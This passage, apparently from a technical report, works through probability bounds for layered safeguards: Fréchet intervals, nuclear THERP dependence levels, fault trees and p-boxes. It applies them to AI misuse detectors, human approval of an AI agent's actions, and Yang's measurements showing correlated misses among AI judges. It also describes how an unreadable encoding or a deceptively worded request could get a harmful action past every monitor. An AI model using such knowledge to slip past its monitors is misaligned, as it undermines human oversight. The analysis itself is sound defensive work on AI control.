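Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control system for generative AI, applies the idea to several detectors that each look for catastrophic misuse. He supposes that some common event, such as a flaw in a policy that every detector relies on, occurs with probability at most g. When it does not occur, the detectors miss independently, with miss rates a₁ to aₙ. Then

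P(all miss) ≤ g + (1 − g) × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 harmful cases, three detectors that each miss 10%, and g = 0.01. At most 10 cases fall under the common event, and the bound counts all of them as missed. Of the other 990, the three detectors together miss one in a thousand, or about one case. So at most about 11 cases get through, a rate of 0.011. A fourth detector of the same quality would lower the bound to 0.0101 and a fifth to 0.01001, but no number of detectors can bring it below 0.01. For certification, Eslamimehr concludes that if a developer must show a joint miss rate below some target, g must be no higher than that target.

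The bound of 0.011 lies between the independent product, 0.001, and the worst case, 0.1. It is lower than the worst case because it assumes independence for 99% of the cases, and that assumption can fail without any dramatic common event. Suppose that 10% of the 990 ordinary cases are hard, so that each detector misses 55% of them, and that each detector misses 5% of the rest. Each detector still misses 10% of the 990, but all three now miss the same 17 or so cases instead of one. The total rises to about 27 in 1,000, well above the bound of 11 in 1,000.

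If the analyst counted the hard cases as part of the common event, g would be about 0.11 and the bound would be worse than the 0.1 that a single detector guarantees. The formula works best when the shared failures come from a rare, distinct event and the remaining misses are unrelated. It works badly when cases vary gradually in difficulty.

### What evidence would fix g

Eslamimehr recommends estimating g from red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system, and from exercises that simulate changes in its inputs. His own experiment compares how ten commercial models answer 84 test cases and does not estimate g.

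Developers could estimate the probabilities of some shared causes from their logs, as nuclear engineers did. If all the detectors depend on one server and pass every request through when it is down, 88 hours of outages a year contribute about 1% to g, provided harmful requests arrive evenly over time. Developers could list other shared causes in the same way, such as a faulty policy update or a text encoding that no detector can read. Any one of them is enough to cause a joint failure, so the sum of their probabilities is an upper limit on g, as for any OR gate.

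The weak point of this method is the list. Lewis and colleagues listed common causes for reactors, including fires, earthquakes, floods and human error, and thought safety depended mainly on defending against each one. They were not convinced that the Rasmussen team had found all the important accident sequences. The study had not treated fire as an important cause of accidents, although the Browns Ferry fire happened before its publication.

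Joint tests can catch causes that nobody has listed. But they also bound the joint miss rate directly, so a developer who has run enough of them doesn't need g or the assumption of independence. An estimate of g is most useful for a shared cause that is too rare to appear in a joint test but whose frequency can be measured separately.

The frequency of a common cause in ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to how often attackers will exploit it. If 1% of ordinary requests use an encoding that no detector can read, g is at least 0.01 for ordinary users. But an attacker who discovers the encoding can use it in every request, which brings g close to 1 for that attacker.

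## Nuclear plant operators: five levels of dependence between human actions

Within five years of the Reactor Safety Study, specialists in human error had replaced its square-root method with a scale of five levels of dependence. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the scale in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the NRC, with the final edition published in 1983. Engineers use the method, called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), to estimate, for example, how often one operator will leave a valve in the wrong position and a colleague will then fail to notice. Analysts seldom have counts of such double errors, so they judge whether the dependence between the two actions is zero, low, moderate, high or complete, and a formula turns the judgement into a probability.

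### From a level to a probability

The calculation starts from a basic error probability, the chance that a person gets a task wrong when no other task influences it. N is this probability for the later of two tasks. The table gives the chance that the later task goes wrong if the earlier one did, then shows an example with two successive checks that each have a basic error probability of 0.01.

| Level | Chance of a second error after a first | With N = 0.01 | Both checks fail |
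|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

In 10,000 jobs, the first person makes an error about 100 times. Under low dependence the second person misses about 6 of those 100 errors, and under high dependence about half of them. Given only the error rates, the joint probability could be anywhere in the Fréchet interval from 0 to 0.01. An analyst who chooses a dependence level is choosing one of five points in that interval.

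The intermediate formulas move the probability of the second error, given the first, a fixed fraction of the way from N to 1. The fraction is a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. If both people have the same basic error probability, this fraction is exactly the phi correlation between their errors, because the probability that both err is N² + fraction × N(1 − N). Choosing "low" therefore means assuming a phi of 0.05, compared with about 0.14 for "moderate" and 0.5 for "high".

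Since the fractions are fixed, every level above zero keeps the second error probability at 5% or more, however good the second person is. The square-root method had no such floor, and in this respect the levels behave more like a beta factor. The scale also has no level between zero and low dependence, although that step multiplies the joint estimate by about 500 when the error probability is 0.0001.

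The scale also excludes negative dependence, so it cannot produce joint probabilities in the part of the Fréchet interval below 0.0001. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, give the example of an operator who fails to start one pump and is then more likely to start the next one correctly. In its 1983 guide to applying the handbook, the NRC tells analysts to estimate such effects directly.

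### When the two error rates differ

Swain and Guttmann give an example of high dependence in which the first task has a basic error probability of 0.01 and the second 0.001. The formula gives a joint error probability of 0.01 × 0.5005, or about 0.005. Reversing the order of the tasks gives about 0.0005.

The figure of 0.005 looks impossible because it exceeds the second task's own error probability of 0.001. Herberger and Boring prove that the formulas agree with Bayes' rule only if the two error probabilities are equal.

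One way to resolve this is to take the definition of N literally, as the error probability of a task in isolation. Swain and Guttmann have matching formulas for the case in which the first task succeeds. Together, the two sets imply that at high dependence the second task's overall error rate is the average of the two basic rates, here 0.0055. A joint probability of 0.005 is then possible, but only because a careful worker errs more than five times as often when working after an unreliable colleague. That can happen, for instance if a checker relaxes because someone else has already done the job. The same effect matters for the Fréchet bounds, which hold for miss rates as they are in the working stack. A miss rate from an isolated test may be too low, and the upper bound calculated from it will then be too low as well.

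Herberger and Boring propose a different scale. Its top level is the highest conditional probability that the two error rates permit. The levels below it are high, intermediate and low dependence, each halfway between the level above and independence. In Swain and Guttmann's example, high dependence then gives a joint probability of about 0.0005 in either order. For two checks with error rates of 0.01, low dependence means the second check fails 13% of the time when the first has failed, more than twice the THERP figure. The scale also has mirror-image levels for negative dependence.

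### Choosing the level

Swain and Guttmann say that no set rules distinguish the three intermediate levels, so they offer guidelines. Dependence increases when two actions are close together in time or space, when they concern the same subsystem, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. They consider zero dependence between people's actions unusual, and complete dependence between two different people somewhat less unusual.

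They illustrate the levels with a tax return. If someone checks a column of figures by adding it from top to bottom again, the check has high dependence on the original work. Adding upwards reduces the dependence to low, but not to zero, because a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 can mislead the person in both directions. If the person waits a day, the second addition is essentially independent of the first. Waiting helps much less with an ambiguous instruction, because the person will probably misread it the same way the next day, so dependence remains high or complete for errors of interpretation.

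The NRC's guide applies the scale to a control room after a small leak of reactor coolant. One experienced operator works the controls while another directs a junior colleague by telephone. The guide assumes that the operator on the telephone will mostly rely on the one at the controls but still catch about half of that person's errors, which is high dependence. The handbook suggests low to moderate dependence between the operators and their shift supervisor.

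Swain and Guttmann advise an analyst who is unsure between two levels of dependence to choose the higher. This is cautious only where an AND gate joins the errors, as when a person and a checker must both err for the task to fail. For a sequence of steps that must all go right, they acknowledge that choosing the higher level makes the estimate more optimistic.

They also want analysts to set the levels aside when something better is available. Their example is a technician who calibrates three instruments with one piece of test equipment and sets up the equipment wrongly 1% of the time. The setup error makes the first instrument seem to need adjusting, so the technician adjusts it. When the second seems to need adjusting too, the technician becomes suspicious 90% of the time and finds the mistake. Otherwise, the technician adjusts the second and third as well. The probability that all three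 end up wrong is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001, a thousand times the probability of three independent errors at 1% each. These percentages are still judgements, but people at the plant can dispute them because they concern specific events.

The NRC later adopted a simpler procedure, described in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, 2005). Analysts record on a worksheet whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they take place in the same location, and whether the crew receives additional cues before the second. They then read the level of dependence from a decision table. The table makes the choice of level easier to repeat and check, but the formulas for the levels still come from THERP.

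### A minimum for a whole string of errors

The estimated probability that every action in a long string fails can be very small even with dependence between neighbouring actions. Suppose four people act in sequence, each with a basic error probability of 0.01 and low dependence on the person before. The probability that all four err is 0.01 × 0.0595 × 0.0595 × 0.0595, or about two in a million. THERP adds to the problem by conditioning each action only on the one before it. Swain and Guttmann admit that this is not entirely valid, but think the basic data are too uncertain to justify a finer model.

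They treat very low joint probabilities as a sign that something is wrong. In one example, three tasks have basic error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. Multiplying these gives 0.000000015, which they call "an unbelievably low error probability" for most human activities. Assuming low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two raises it to 0.000027, almost 1,800 times as much. If the joint probability still looks too low, they advise the analyst to reconsider the dependence levels.

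Analysts later began setting a minimum for the joint error probability. The NRC's guidance for SPAR-H applies a minimum of 0.00001 as its last step, after the adjustment for dependence. Other minimums in use range from 0.0001 to 0.000001. With a minimum of 0.00001, the joint error probability for the four people above is five times the calculated value, and adding a fifth person would not reduce it further.

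The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) found no consensus on how to set such minimums and proposed a set of values for different types of accident. There is little empirical support for any one of them, and the SPAR-H figure is based partly on the rate of cardiac death. Even so, a minimum allows for causes of failure that no one included in the analysis, which the levels cannot do.

### How good are the levels?

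Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions because they gave plausible results. They rejected a logarithmic scale because they thought an analyst using it would often underestimate human error. For two tasks with basic error probabilities of 0.003, it gave a joint probability of only 0.00004 at low dependence. They had also used a scale with conditional probabilities of roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, but dropped it because they found the jump from zero to low dependence much too large. Their final choice of 5%, 15% and 50% was "interim", and they doubted that anyone would ever fully resolve the problem. The NRC's 1983 guide nevertheless uses the same three figures as shortcuts when the basic error probability is 0.01 or less.

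So the scale records what two experienced specialists found believable for nuclear plant work. Using it is better than assuming independence, but no experiment showed that a second operator misses 15% of a colleague's errors when an analyst rates the dependence between them "moderate".

Different analysts may also choose different levels for the same situation. In a US empirical study, the NRC had several teams apply each method of human reliability analysis so that it could separate the effect of the analysts from that of the method. The study identified parts of the methods that analysts are liable to apply differently, with different results. If two checks each fail with probability 0.01, a disagreement of one dependence level changes the estimated probability that both fail by a factor of between 2 and 6.

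Specialists disagree about how often dependence matters. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* assumes that analysts should not expect to apply dependence often, and offers guidance against overusing it. This seems to contradict Swain and Guttmann's view that zero dependence is unusual. The two positions are closer for routine work, since Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure once an operator has started to follow it, though not when one person checks another's work.

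Newer methods try to describe why one error leads to another. In the NRC's model for its IDHEAS family of methods, the analyst asks how the failure of a first action changes the context of later ones. Two actions may use the same system, for example, or come so close together that the crew has little time for the second. The NRC invited comments on the guidance in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), so the method was still open to revision more than forty years after THERP. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, still call dependence a critical source of uncertainty, particularly when operators must take several timed actions under growing stress, as when a plant loses all its power. They propose replacing predefined levels with a network of conditional probabilities.

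### Two people who approve an AI agent's action

Suppose an AI agent asks permission to run a command that would delete customer records, and two employees must approve it in turn. Assume that each, working alone, would wrongly approve 10% of harmful commands. The THERP formulas then give these probabilities that a harmful command gets past both:

| Level | Second approves after the first has | Both approve |
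|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

The guidelines for choosing a level apply with little change. If the two employees sit on the same team, read the same summary written by the agent, and decide within a minute of each other, they resemble the two control room operators, and high dependence is a reasonable starting point. The second approval then roughly halves the risk, whereas multiplying the rates would give a tenfold reduction. An employer could argue for a lower level by hiding the first decision from the second person, or by having them read the command itself instead of the summary. But as the tax return example suggests, two people who work apart may still misunderstand an ambiguous command in the same way.

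The percentages are much harder to transfer. Swain and Guttmann chose them for tasks with error probabilities of around 0.01 or below, in plants where trained crews follow written procedures. People who approve hundreds of agent requests a day may stop reading them, and their error rates may then change from hour to hour. Also, nobody is trying to make plant operators slip, but an agent that pursues a harmful goal, or an attacker who controls its inputs, can word a request to mislead both reviewers. None of the scale's levels covers deliberate deception of this kind.

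The order of the reviewers also changes the result if their miss rates differ. Suppose a junior employee who misses 20% of harmful commands reviews first, followed by a senior one who misses 2% when working alone. At high dependence, the formula puts the chance that both miss a harmful command at 0.2 × 0.51, or 10.2%. With the senior employee first, it is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. The 10.2% figure is about five times the senior employee's own miss rate, so it can be right only if the junior's approval makes the senior much less careful. If the senior decides without knowing what the junior decided, the chance that both miss cannot exceed 2%.

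An employer can directly test part of this dependence by inserting harmful commands that carry a false first approval and counting how often the second reviewer approves them too. Comparing this rate with the second reviewer's miss rate on the same commands without the approval shows how much the first decision influences the second. The test leaves out the dependence that comes from commands both reviewers find difficult, which only testing them jointly can capture.

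## A fault tree for a pressure tank: intervals and probability boxes

An assessor can drop the independence assumption from a whole fault tree by applying the Fréchet bounds at the lowest gates and passing the resulting intervals up to the gates above. Ferson and colleagues do this for a tree that William Vesely and colleagues published in a 1981 handbook. The tree describes a pump that fills a tank with compressed air, and its top event is the tank rupturing during pumping.

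An operator starts the system by pressing a switch. This closes a first relay, which holds itself closed and also closes a second relay. The second relay powers the pump. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens the second relay and the pump stops. A timer backs up the pressure switch. If the pump runs continuously for 60 seconds, the timer opens the first relay and shuts the system down.

The tank ruptures if it is defective and bursts at a pressure it should withstand. It also ruptures if the second relay sticks closed, because then nothing stops the pump, or if the pressure switch sticks and the emergency shutdown fails. The emergency shutdown fails if the start switch, the first relay or the timer sticks. The tree therefore has four OR gates and one AND gate, which joins the pressure switch to the emergency shutdown.

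Ferson and colleagues assume that in a million demands on the system, the tank itself fails 5 times, the first relay, second relay and start switch 30 times each, and the pressure switch and timer 100 times each. The table shows how these figures combine up the tree under four sets of assumptions, in failures per million demands.

| Event | All independent | Partly known, weak link at the AND gate | Partly known, AND gate unknown | No assumptions |
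|---|---|---|---|---|
| First relay or timer sticks | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 to 130 |
| Shutdown fails | 160 | 130 | 130 | 100 to 160 |
| Pressure switch sticks and shutdown fails | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Pump does not stop | 30 | 30 | 30 to 130 | 30 to 130 |
| Tank ruptures | 35 | 35 | 35 to 135 | 30 to 135 |

If all failures are independent, the pressure switch and its backup fail together about once in 60 million demands. Nearly all of the total risk, 35 per million, then comes from the second relay and the tank.

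With no assumptions, the total could be as high as 135. This would happen if the timer and the pressure switch stuck on exactly the same demands, perhaps because both had contacts from the same faulty batch, and none of these demands coincided with the other causes of rupture. The total could be as low as 30 if the tank failed only when the second relay also stuck, and the pressure switch never stuck when the shutdown failed. Both patterns fit the six failure rates, so the interval is sharp.

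Almost all of the interval's width comes from the AND gate, as with the care robot's two redundant checkers. If the assessor assumes independence there but not at the four OR gates, the interval is only 30 to 35.

### Partial knowledge

Engineers usually know something about dependence, and the two middle columns show how that knowledge affects the result. Ferson and colleagues suppose that an analyst is confident that tank defects are independent of everything else, and that the start switch fails independently of the first relay and the timer. The analyst also thinks that the first relay sticks only when the timer does, but knows nothing about how the second relay's failures relate to failures of the components below it in the tree.

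In the first version, the analyst also knows that the correlation between the pressure switch and the failure of the shutdown is 0.15. The interval for the rupture is then less than 0.2% wide, at almost exactly 35. In the second version, the analyst knows nothing about that dependence, and the interval becomes 35 to 135. The analyst's other knowledge raises the lower end from 30 to 35 but does not change the upper end.

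The narrow interval in the first version depends on what a correlation of 0.15 means. Ferson and colleagues use it as the parameter of a Frank copula, one of many copula families. For events as rare as these, a Frank parameter of 0.15 makes a joint failure only about 12% more likely than under independence. With a phi correlation of 0.15, the pressure switch and the shutdown would fail together about 17 times per million, more than a thousand times as often as with the Frank copula. The upper limit for the rupture would rise from 35 to about 52. An analyst who reads "correlation 0.15" in a report therefore needs to know which kind of correlation it is.

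The component rates are uncertain too, so Ferson and colleagues replace them with ranges. The pressure switch, for example, sticks between 50 and 150 times per million demands, and the second relay between 25 and 35 times. Raising an input never lowers the output probability of an AND or OR gate, so the lower ends of the input ranges give the lower end of the result, and the upper ends give the upper end.

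With these ranges, and with the weak link at the AND gate, the rupture probability is between 29 and 41 per million. With the same ranges and no assumptions about dependence, it is between 25 and about 190 per million. Not knowing the dependence widens the interval much more than an uncertainty of up to 50% in the separate rates does.

All these intervals are valid only if the tree is right. If the tank can rupture in a way that the tree leaves out, such as a blow from a vehicle, the true probability may lie above the upper limit.

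### When an event appears twice

Each event appears only once in the pressure-tank tree, but in many trees one fault contributes to several branches. Suppose two filters run on the same server and both let every request through when it is down. Each filter's model misses 1% of harmful requests, and the server is down for 0.1% of them. A filter fails if its model misses the request or the server is down, and harm occurs if both filters fail, so the outage appears in both branches.

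Applying the independence formulas gate by gate gives each filter a failure rate of about 1.1%, and a joint rate of 1.1% × 1.1%, or 0.012%. The joint rate is wrong even if the two models and the server fail independently. A server outage disables both filters, so at least 0.1% of harmful requests get past them. The correct joint rate is about 0.11%, nine times as high.

The Fréchet bounds avoid this problem. Applied gate by gate, they give a joint rate between 0% and 1.1%, which includes the correct figure. They are valid for any dependence between a gate's two inputs, including dependence created by a shared event. But the joint rate cannot be as low as 0%, since outages alone let 0.1% through. The lower bound misses this because the calculation at the top gate uses only each filter's total failure rate and ignores that the same outages contribute to both.

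The solution here is to rewrite the tree so that the outage appears only once. In the new tree, harm occurs if the server is down or both models miss. The bounds become 0.1% to 1.1%, and no further calculation can narrow them.

Repeating an event in the tree can also make the upper limit too high. Suppose that text and images have separate filters, each out of order on 1% of days, and that one reviewer, absent on 1% of days, backs up both. Harm can occur only when the reviewer is absent and at least one filter is out of order, so it can occur on at most 1% of days. Treating text and images as separate branches gives each an upper limit of 1%, and adding them gives 2%. Rewriting the tree so that the reviewer appears once gives the correct limit of 1%.

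The same thing happens when an uncertain number appears more than once in a formula. The formula for the joint failure rate given phi contains the miss rates a and b several times each. Ferson and colleagues take a phi of 0.2, with a between 4.5% and 5.5% and b between 0.5% and 1.5%. If each appearance of a and b varies separately, the joint rate is between 0.312% and 0.642%. Cutting each range into ten parts, calculating all 100 combinations and combining the results gives 0.315% to 0.637%. Both intervals contain every possible value, but the second is narrower.

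Some trees contain repeated events that no rewriting can remove. Theodore Hailperin proved that linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of constraints allows, gives the sharpest bounds for any such tree, but it can take too long for large trees. Even with independent basic events, calculating the exact probability of the top event is NP-hard when shared events link the branches. Finding a valid but loose interval takes much less computation, which Ferson and colleagues estimate at about four calculations for each uncertain input.

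### From events to amounts

The top of a fault tree is an event that either happens or does not. Assessors may also need to know how large the harm is, such as how much money a company loses or how many people are hurt. This amount has a distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the amount is x or less.

If an assessor cannot determine F exactly, a probability box, or p-box, can enclose it between a lower and an upper curve. For every x,

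lower curve at x ≤ F(x) ≤ upper curve at x.

Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, give an example of a p-box in which the probability that an amount is below 10 lies between 0% and 25%, and the 95th percentile lies between 18.5 and 26. The distance between the p-box's two curves reflects what the assessor does not know, and their slope reflects how much the amount varies. If the curves coincide, the p-box is an ordinary distribution. If the assessor knows only a minimum and a maximum, the p-box is an interval.

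*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) reviews several ways to construct a p-box, including from imprecise measurements and from known limits on an amount. Suppose a company knows only that a certain kind of loss is between 0 and 1 million dollars and averages 0.2 million. The chance of a loss of at least 0.5 million then cannot exceed 40%, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.2 million. Repeating this reasoning for every amount gives one of the two curves that bound the p-box.

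A p-box also arises when someone adds two amounts whose distributions are known exactly but whose dependence is not. Calculating limits on such a sum is called dependency bounds analysis. According to Ferson and colleagues, Andrey Kolmogorov posed the problem and Makarov solved it in 1981. In 1987, Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer extended the solution to other operations, such as multiplying positive amounts. In 1990, Williamson and Downs gave algorithms that also accept p-boxes as inputs.

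Let X and Y be the two amounts, with distribution functions F and G. For any total z, the limits are:

lower limit on P(X + Y ≤ z) = the largest value of max(0, F(x) + G(y) − 1) over all x and y with x + y = z

upper limit on P(X + Y ≤ z) = the smallest value of min(1, F(x) + G(y)) over all x and y with x + y = z.

Both come from the Fréchet bounds. For any split of the total z into two parts, x and y, if X is at most x and Y is at most y, then their sum is at most z. The probability that the sum is at most z is therefore at least the probability of this AND event, which is at least F(x) + G(y) − 1. If the sum is at most z, then X is at most x or Y is at most y, since otherwise the sum would be larger than z. The probability that the sum is at most z is therefore at most the probability of this OR event, which is at most F(x) + G(y). Every split gives valid limits, and the formulas use the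 tightest ones.

If F and G are themselves uncertain, the lower limit uses the lower curves of their p-boxes and the upper limit uses the upper curves.

### Two losses between 0 and 1

Suppose an AI service can lose money each year through fraud and through leaked records. Each loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million dollars, and a total loss of 1.9 million would exhaust the company's reserve.

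If the losses are independent, the chance that they total at least 1.9 million is 0.005. This is the area of the corner of the unit square where the losses add up to 1.9 or more, a right triangle with two sides of length 0.1.

If the losses are perfectly correlated, they are always equal, so both must be at least 0.95 million. The chance of this is 0.05, ten times as high.

In the worst case, the probability that the two losses total at least 1.9 is 0.10. A total of 1.9 requires at least one loss to be 0.95 or more. Each loss reaches that level 5% of the time, so at least one does so at most 10% of the time. The probability reaches this limit if the second loss equals 1.9 minus the first whenever the first is above 0.9. A loss of 0.92 then comes with one of 0.98, and a loss of 0.99 with one of 0.91. The total is exactly 1.9 in the 10% of years when the first loss is above 0.9. In the other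 years, both losses are below 0.9 and can combine in any way.

Perfect correlation is less dangerous here because it pairs the largest losses with each other. Two losses of 0.99 in the same year overshoot the threshold, while two losses of 0.94 just miss it. The worst arrangement pairs each very large loss with a somewhat smaller one, so that together they still exceed the threshold.

| Total of at least | Independent | Perfect correlation | Worst case |
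|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1.99 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The worst case is always twice the figure for perfect correlation, and its ratio to the independent figure grows from 4 at a total of 1.5 million to 200 at 1.99 million. But each entry in the last column needs its own arrangement of the losses. A single arrangement that produced them all would spread the total evenly between 1 and 2 million, for an average of 1.5 million, whereas the total must average 1 million because each loss averages 0.5 million. The p-box as a whole is therefore too pessimistic for someone who needs the probabilities for several thresholds at once, although each single limit is attainable.

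The worst case also depends on what the company cares about. If the company cares about how far losses exceed the reserve, perfect correlation is worse. The average excess over 1.9 million dollars is then 2,500 dollars a year, whereas the total never exceeds 1.9 million under the arrangement that reaches the threshold most often. Banks face a similar choice when they add up losses from different kinds of risk.

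Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, contrast this with adding two plain ranges, where allowing every pairing of values is always the most cautious choice. No single form of dependence is always the most cautious for probabilities, so an analyst must calculate the limits directly.

Partial knowledge often does little to tighten the limits on extreme outcomes. Suppose the company is sure that the dependence is positive, meaning that the two losses are both small at least as often as independent losses would be. Both are then below 0.95 million at least 90.25% of the time, so the upper limit on the chance that they total 1.9 million or more falls only from 0.10 to 0.0975. The 0.10 limit doesn't even depend on the distribution of the second loss. If the company knew only that the second loss was between 0 and 1 million, the limit would still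 be 0.10, because the first loss would have to be at least 0.9 million for the total to reach 1.9 million.

### Why trying every correlation can miss the extremes

Analysts who are unsure about dependence often repeat a simulation with correlations from −1 to 1 and report the range of results. For the two losses, a simulation with the usual Gaussian copula gives a probability of at most 0.05, at a correlation of 1, but the true maximum is 0.10.

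The simulation misses it because each correlation is compatible with many forms of dependence, and the software tries only one. In the worst arrangement above, the company's two losses could be equal whenever they are below 0.9, which gives a correlation of 0.998. Below 0.9, the second loss could instead equal 0.9 minus the first, which gives a correlation of −0.46. Mixing the two patterns produces any correlation in between, including zero. The probability of a total of at least 1.9 is 0.10 in every case, so two uncorrelated losses can exhaust the reserve twenty times as often as two independent ones.

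Ferson and Siegrist compare the procedure to drawing every straight line through a point and claiming to have covered every possible curve. In their example, two amounts are each uniform between 1 and 25. Their sum falls below 10 about 5% of the time under independence, and up to one third of the time with no assumption about their dependence. Ferson and colleagues calculated the limits for a similar pair, each uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 25. Knowing that the correlation was exactly zero did not narrow the limits in the tails at all. Knowing that it was 0.5 narrowed them slightly in the middle and hardly at all in the tails.

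Some analysts skip the search and simulate the strongest possible correlation, assuming this must be conservative. That correlation does give the sum its largest variance. Some writers treat the result as an upper limit, which Ferson and colleagues warn against, though they find the method useful for practical cases.

### A list of common errors

Ferson and colleagues list sixteen "myths" about dependence. One is that a range of correlations can stand in for all possible dependence. Several others also matter for layered safeguards.

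One misconception is that small correlations can safely be ignored. Ferson and colleagues trace it to a 1992 paper by Smith and colleagues, which made the claim only for estimates of averages. The average total of the two losses above is 1 million regardless of how they depend on each other, but the chance that the total reaches 1.9 million can be anything from 0 to 0.10.

Another mistaken assumption is that independence carries over from one pair to the next. Suppose a stack has layers A, B and C in that order, where A and C are copies of the same model and B is unrelated to it. A team that tested only neighbouring layers would find that A and B fail independently, as do B and C, but would miss that A and C always fail together.

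Perfect dependence between A and B, and between B and C, does not imply perfect dependence between A and C either. If B misses 20% of harmful cases, A might miss half of those cases and C the other half. A and C would then never miss the same case, so together they would stop every harmful case, even though adding B to either one would stop no more.

People also wrongly assume that they can enter any set of pairwise correlations into a model. If X is strongly positively correlated with both Y and Z, then Y and Z cannot be strongly negatively correlated. Correlations that an analyst invents or gathers from different studies can break this rule. An early version of the simulation program @Risk accepted impossible sets without checking them.

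Ferson and colleagues are more hesitant about the idea that analysts should model the causes of dependence until only independent variables remain. They call it an opinion rather than a myth, and object that it soon becomes unworkable. One of their examples is estimating the risk that an exploding rocket booster at Cape Canaveral starts a wildfire in the Everglades. The fragments' mass and surface area depend on each other, as do wind, humidity and the dryness of the vegetation. Removing every dependence would require modelling both the explosion and the weather.

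The last error on the list is to think that independence has one meaning when probabilities are known only as ranges. Several definitions that agree for exact probabilities can give different numbers for ranges, so a fault tree with interval inputs needs a definition of "independent".

### Software

Popular simulation programs do not compute the limits described above. When Ferson and colleagues wrote in 2004, one of these programs, Analytica, did not accept correlations as inputs, in order to make users model the underlying causes instead.

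Specialised programs can compute p-boxes. In the early 2010s, Ferson and Siegrist listed free demonstration programs, Ferson's commercial program RAMAS Risk Calc, an Excel add-in developed for NASA, and an R package in preparation. The programs' methods accept numbers, ranges, distributions and p-boxes as inputs. For each operation, the analyst can assume independence, perfect dependence or opposite dependence, or make no assumption about dependence. The result is a p-box. The algorithms approximate its smooth curves with steps and round them outwards so that the approximation cannot exclude the true distribution.

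Ferson and Siegrist note that a calculation that assumes nothing about dependence takes less computing than a simulation that assumes independence. A spreadsheet is enough for the two losses. The first column lists possible values of one loss, the second gives the other loss needed for a total of 1.9 million, and the third adds the probabilities that each loss reaches its listed value. The smallest sum, 0.10, is the upper limit on the probability that the total reaches 1.9 million.

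## Rule filters and AI judges on 1,119 agent actions: measured joint misses

Yang ran the same harmful cases through several gates for AI agents' actions and counted how often the gates missed the same ones. Pairs of AI judges missed the same actions far more often than they would if their misses were independent. A rule filter and an AI judge both missed about as many as independence predicts, although there is too little data to prove that they fail independently.

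The test set contains 1,119 proposed actions, each with a label: allow, warn or block. Only the 560 actions labelled "block" count towards the miss rates. The actions come from three collections:

- The first has 300 actions and is the benchmark on which the developers tuned the rule filter.
- The second has 630. The same project wrote it later and patched the rules when an action exposed a gap.
- The third has 189 and covers areas such as cloud accounts and databases, for which the default rules were not written. A language model helped to write these actions, and the project kept only those whose label an independent human annotator confirmed.

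The rule filter is a list of 174 text patterns and uses no language model. It belongs to AgentTrust, a system that Yang also developed. The four judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, are general chat models. Every layer outputs allow, warn, block or review, and "review" sends the action to a person. The judges' input left out the human-written description of each action, because in 126 of the 560 harmful cases it contained a word that revealed the answer.

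### Two pairs with the same bounds

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. The rule filter missed 75, or 13.4%. The table compares two pairs, both including Opus, and "review" counts as a catch.

| | Haiku and Opus | Rule filter and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Fréchet interval for joint misses | 0% to 10.5% | 0% to 10.5% |
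| Product of the rates | 1.1% (6 actions) | 1.4% (8 actions) |
| Observed joint misses | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| 95% interval around the observed rate | 3.5% to 7.4% | 0.5% to 2.6% |

The separate miss rates put the same upper limit on joint misses for both pairs. That limit is Opus's miss rate, which is no higher than its partner's in either pair. From these rates alone, an assessor would expect Haiku to be a slightly better partner for Opus than the rule filter.

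Haiku missed 29 (49%) of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, compared with only 10.5% of harmful actions overall. The rule filter missed 7 of the 59 (12%), which is close to its usual rate. On the scale that nuclear analysts use for dependence between human errors, Haiku's 49% is a little below "high" dependence, which would give 55% here. Adding Haiku cuts the risk that Opus leaves by about half, while multiplying their miss rates would give a more than ninefold reduction.

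The error from assuming independence grows as judges are added. Counting "review" as a miss, the four judges have miss rates of 9.8%, 10.9%, 13.6% and 19.1%. If they failed independently, they would all miss the same action about once in 3,600, so there would probably be no such case in 560 actions. All four missed 19 of the 560, roughly 120 times the expected number. The rule filter stopped 17 of those 19.

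All five layers missed the two remaining actions, which are 0.36% of the total, whereas multiplying the layers' individual miss rates predicts 0.004%. Two events are too few for a precise rate, but the lower end of the 95% interval is still about eleven times the prediction. One layer fails almost independently of the judges, but the judges' failures still depend on each other.

### How many independent layers is a pair worth?

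Yang turns a joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of harmful actions, if each missed at the average rate of the real layers. The average is the geometric mean g of their miss rates. If n such layers are independent, they all miss with probability gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint rate and solving for n gives

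n = ln P(all miss) / ln g.

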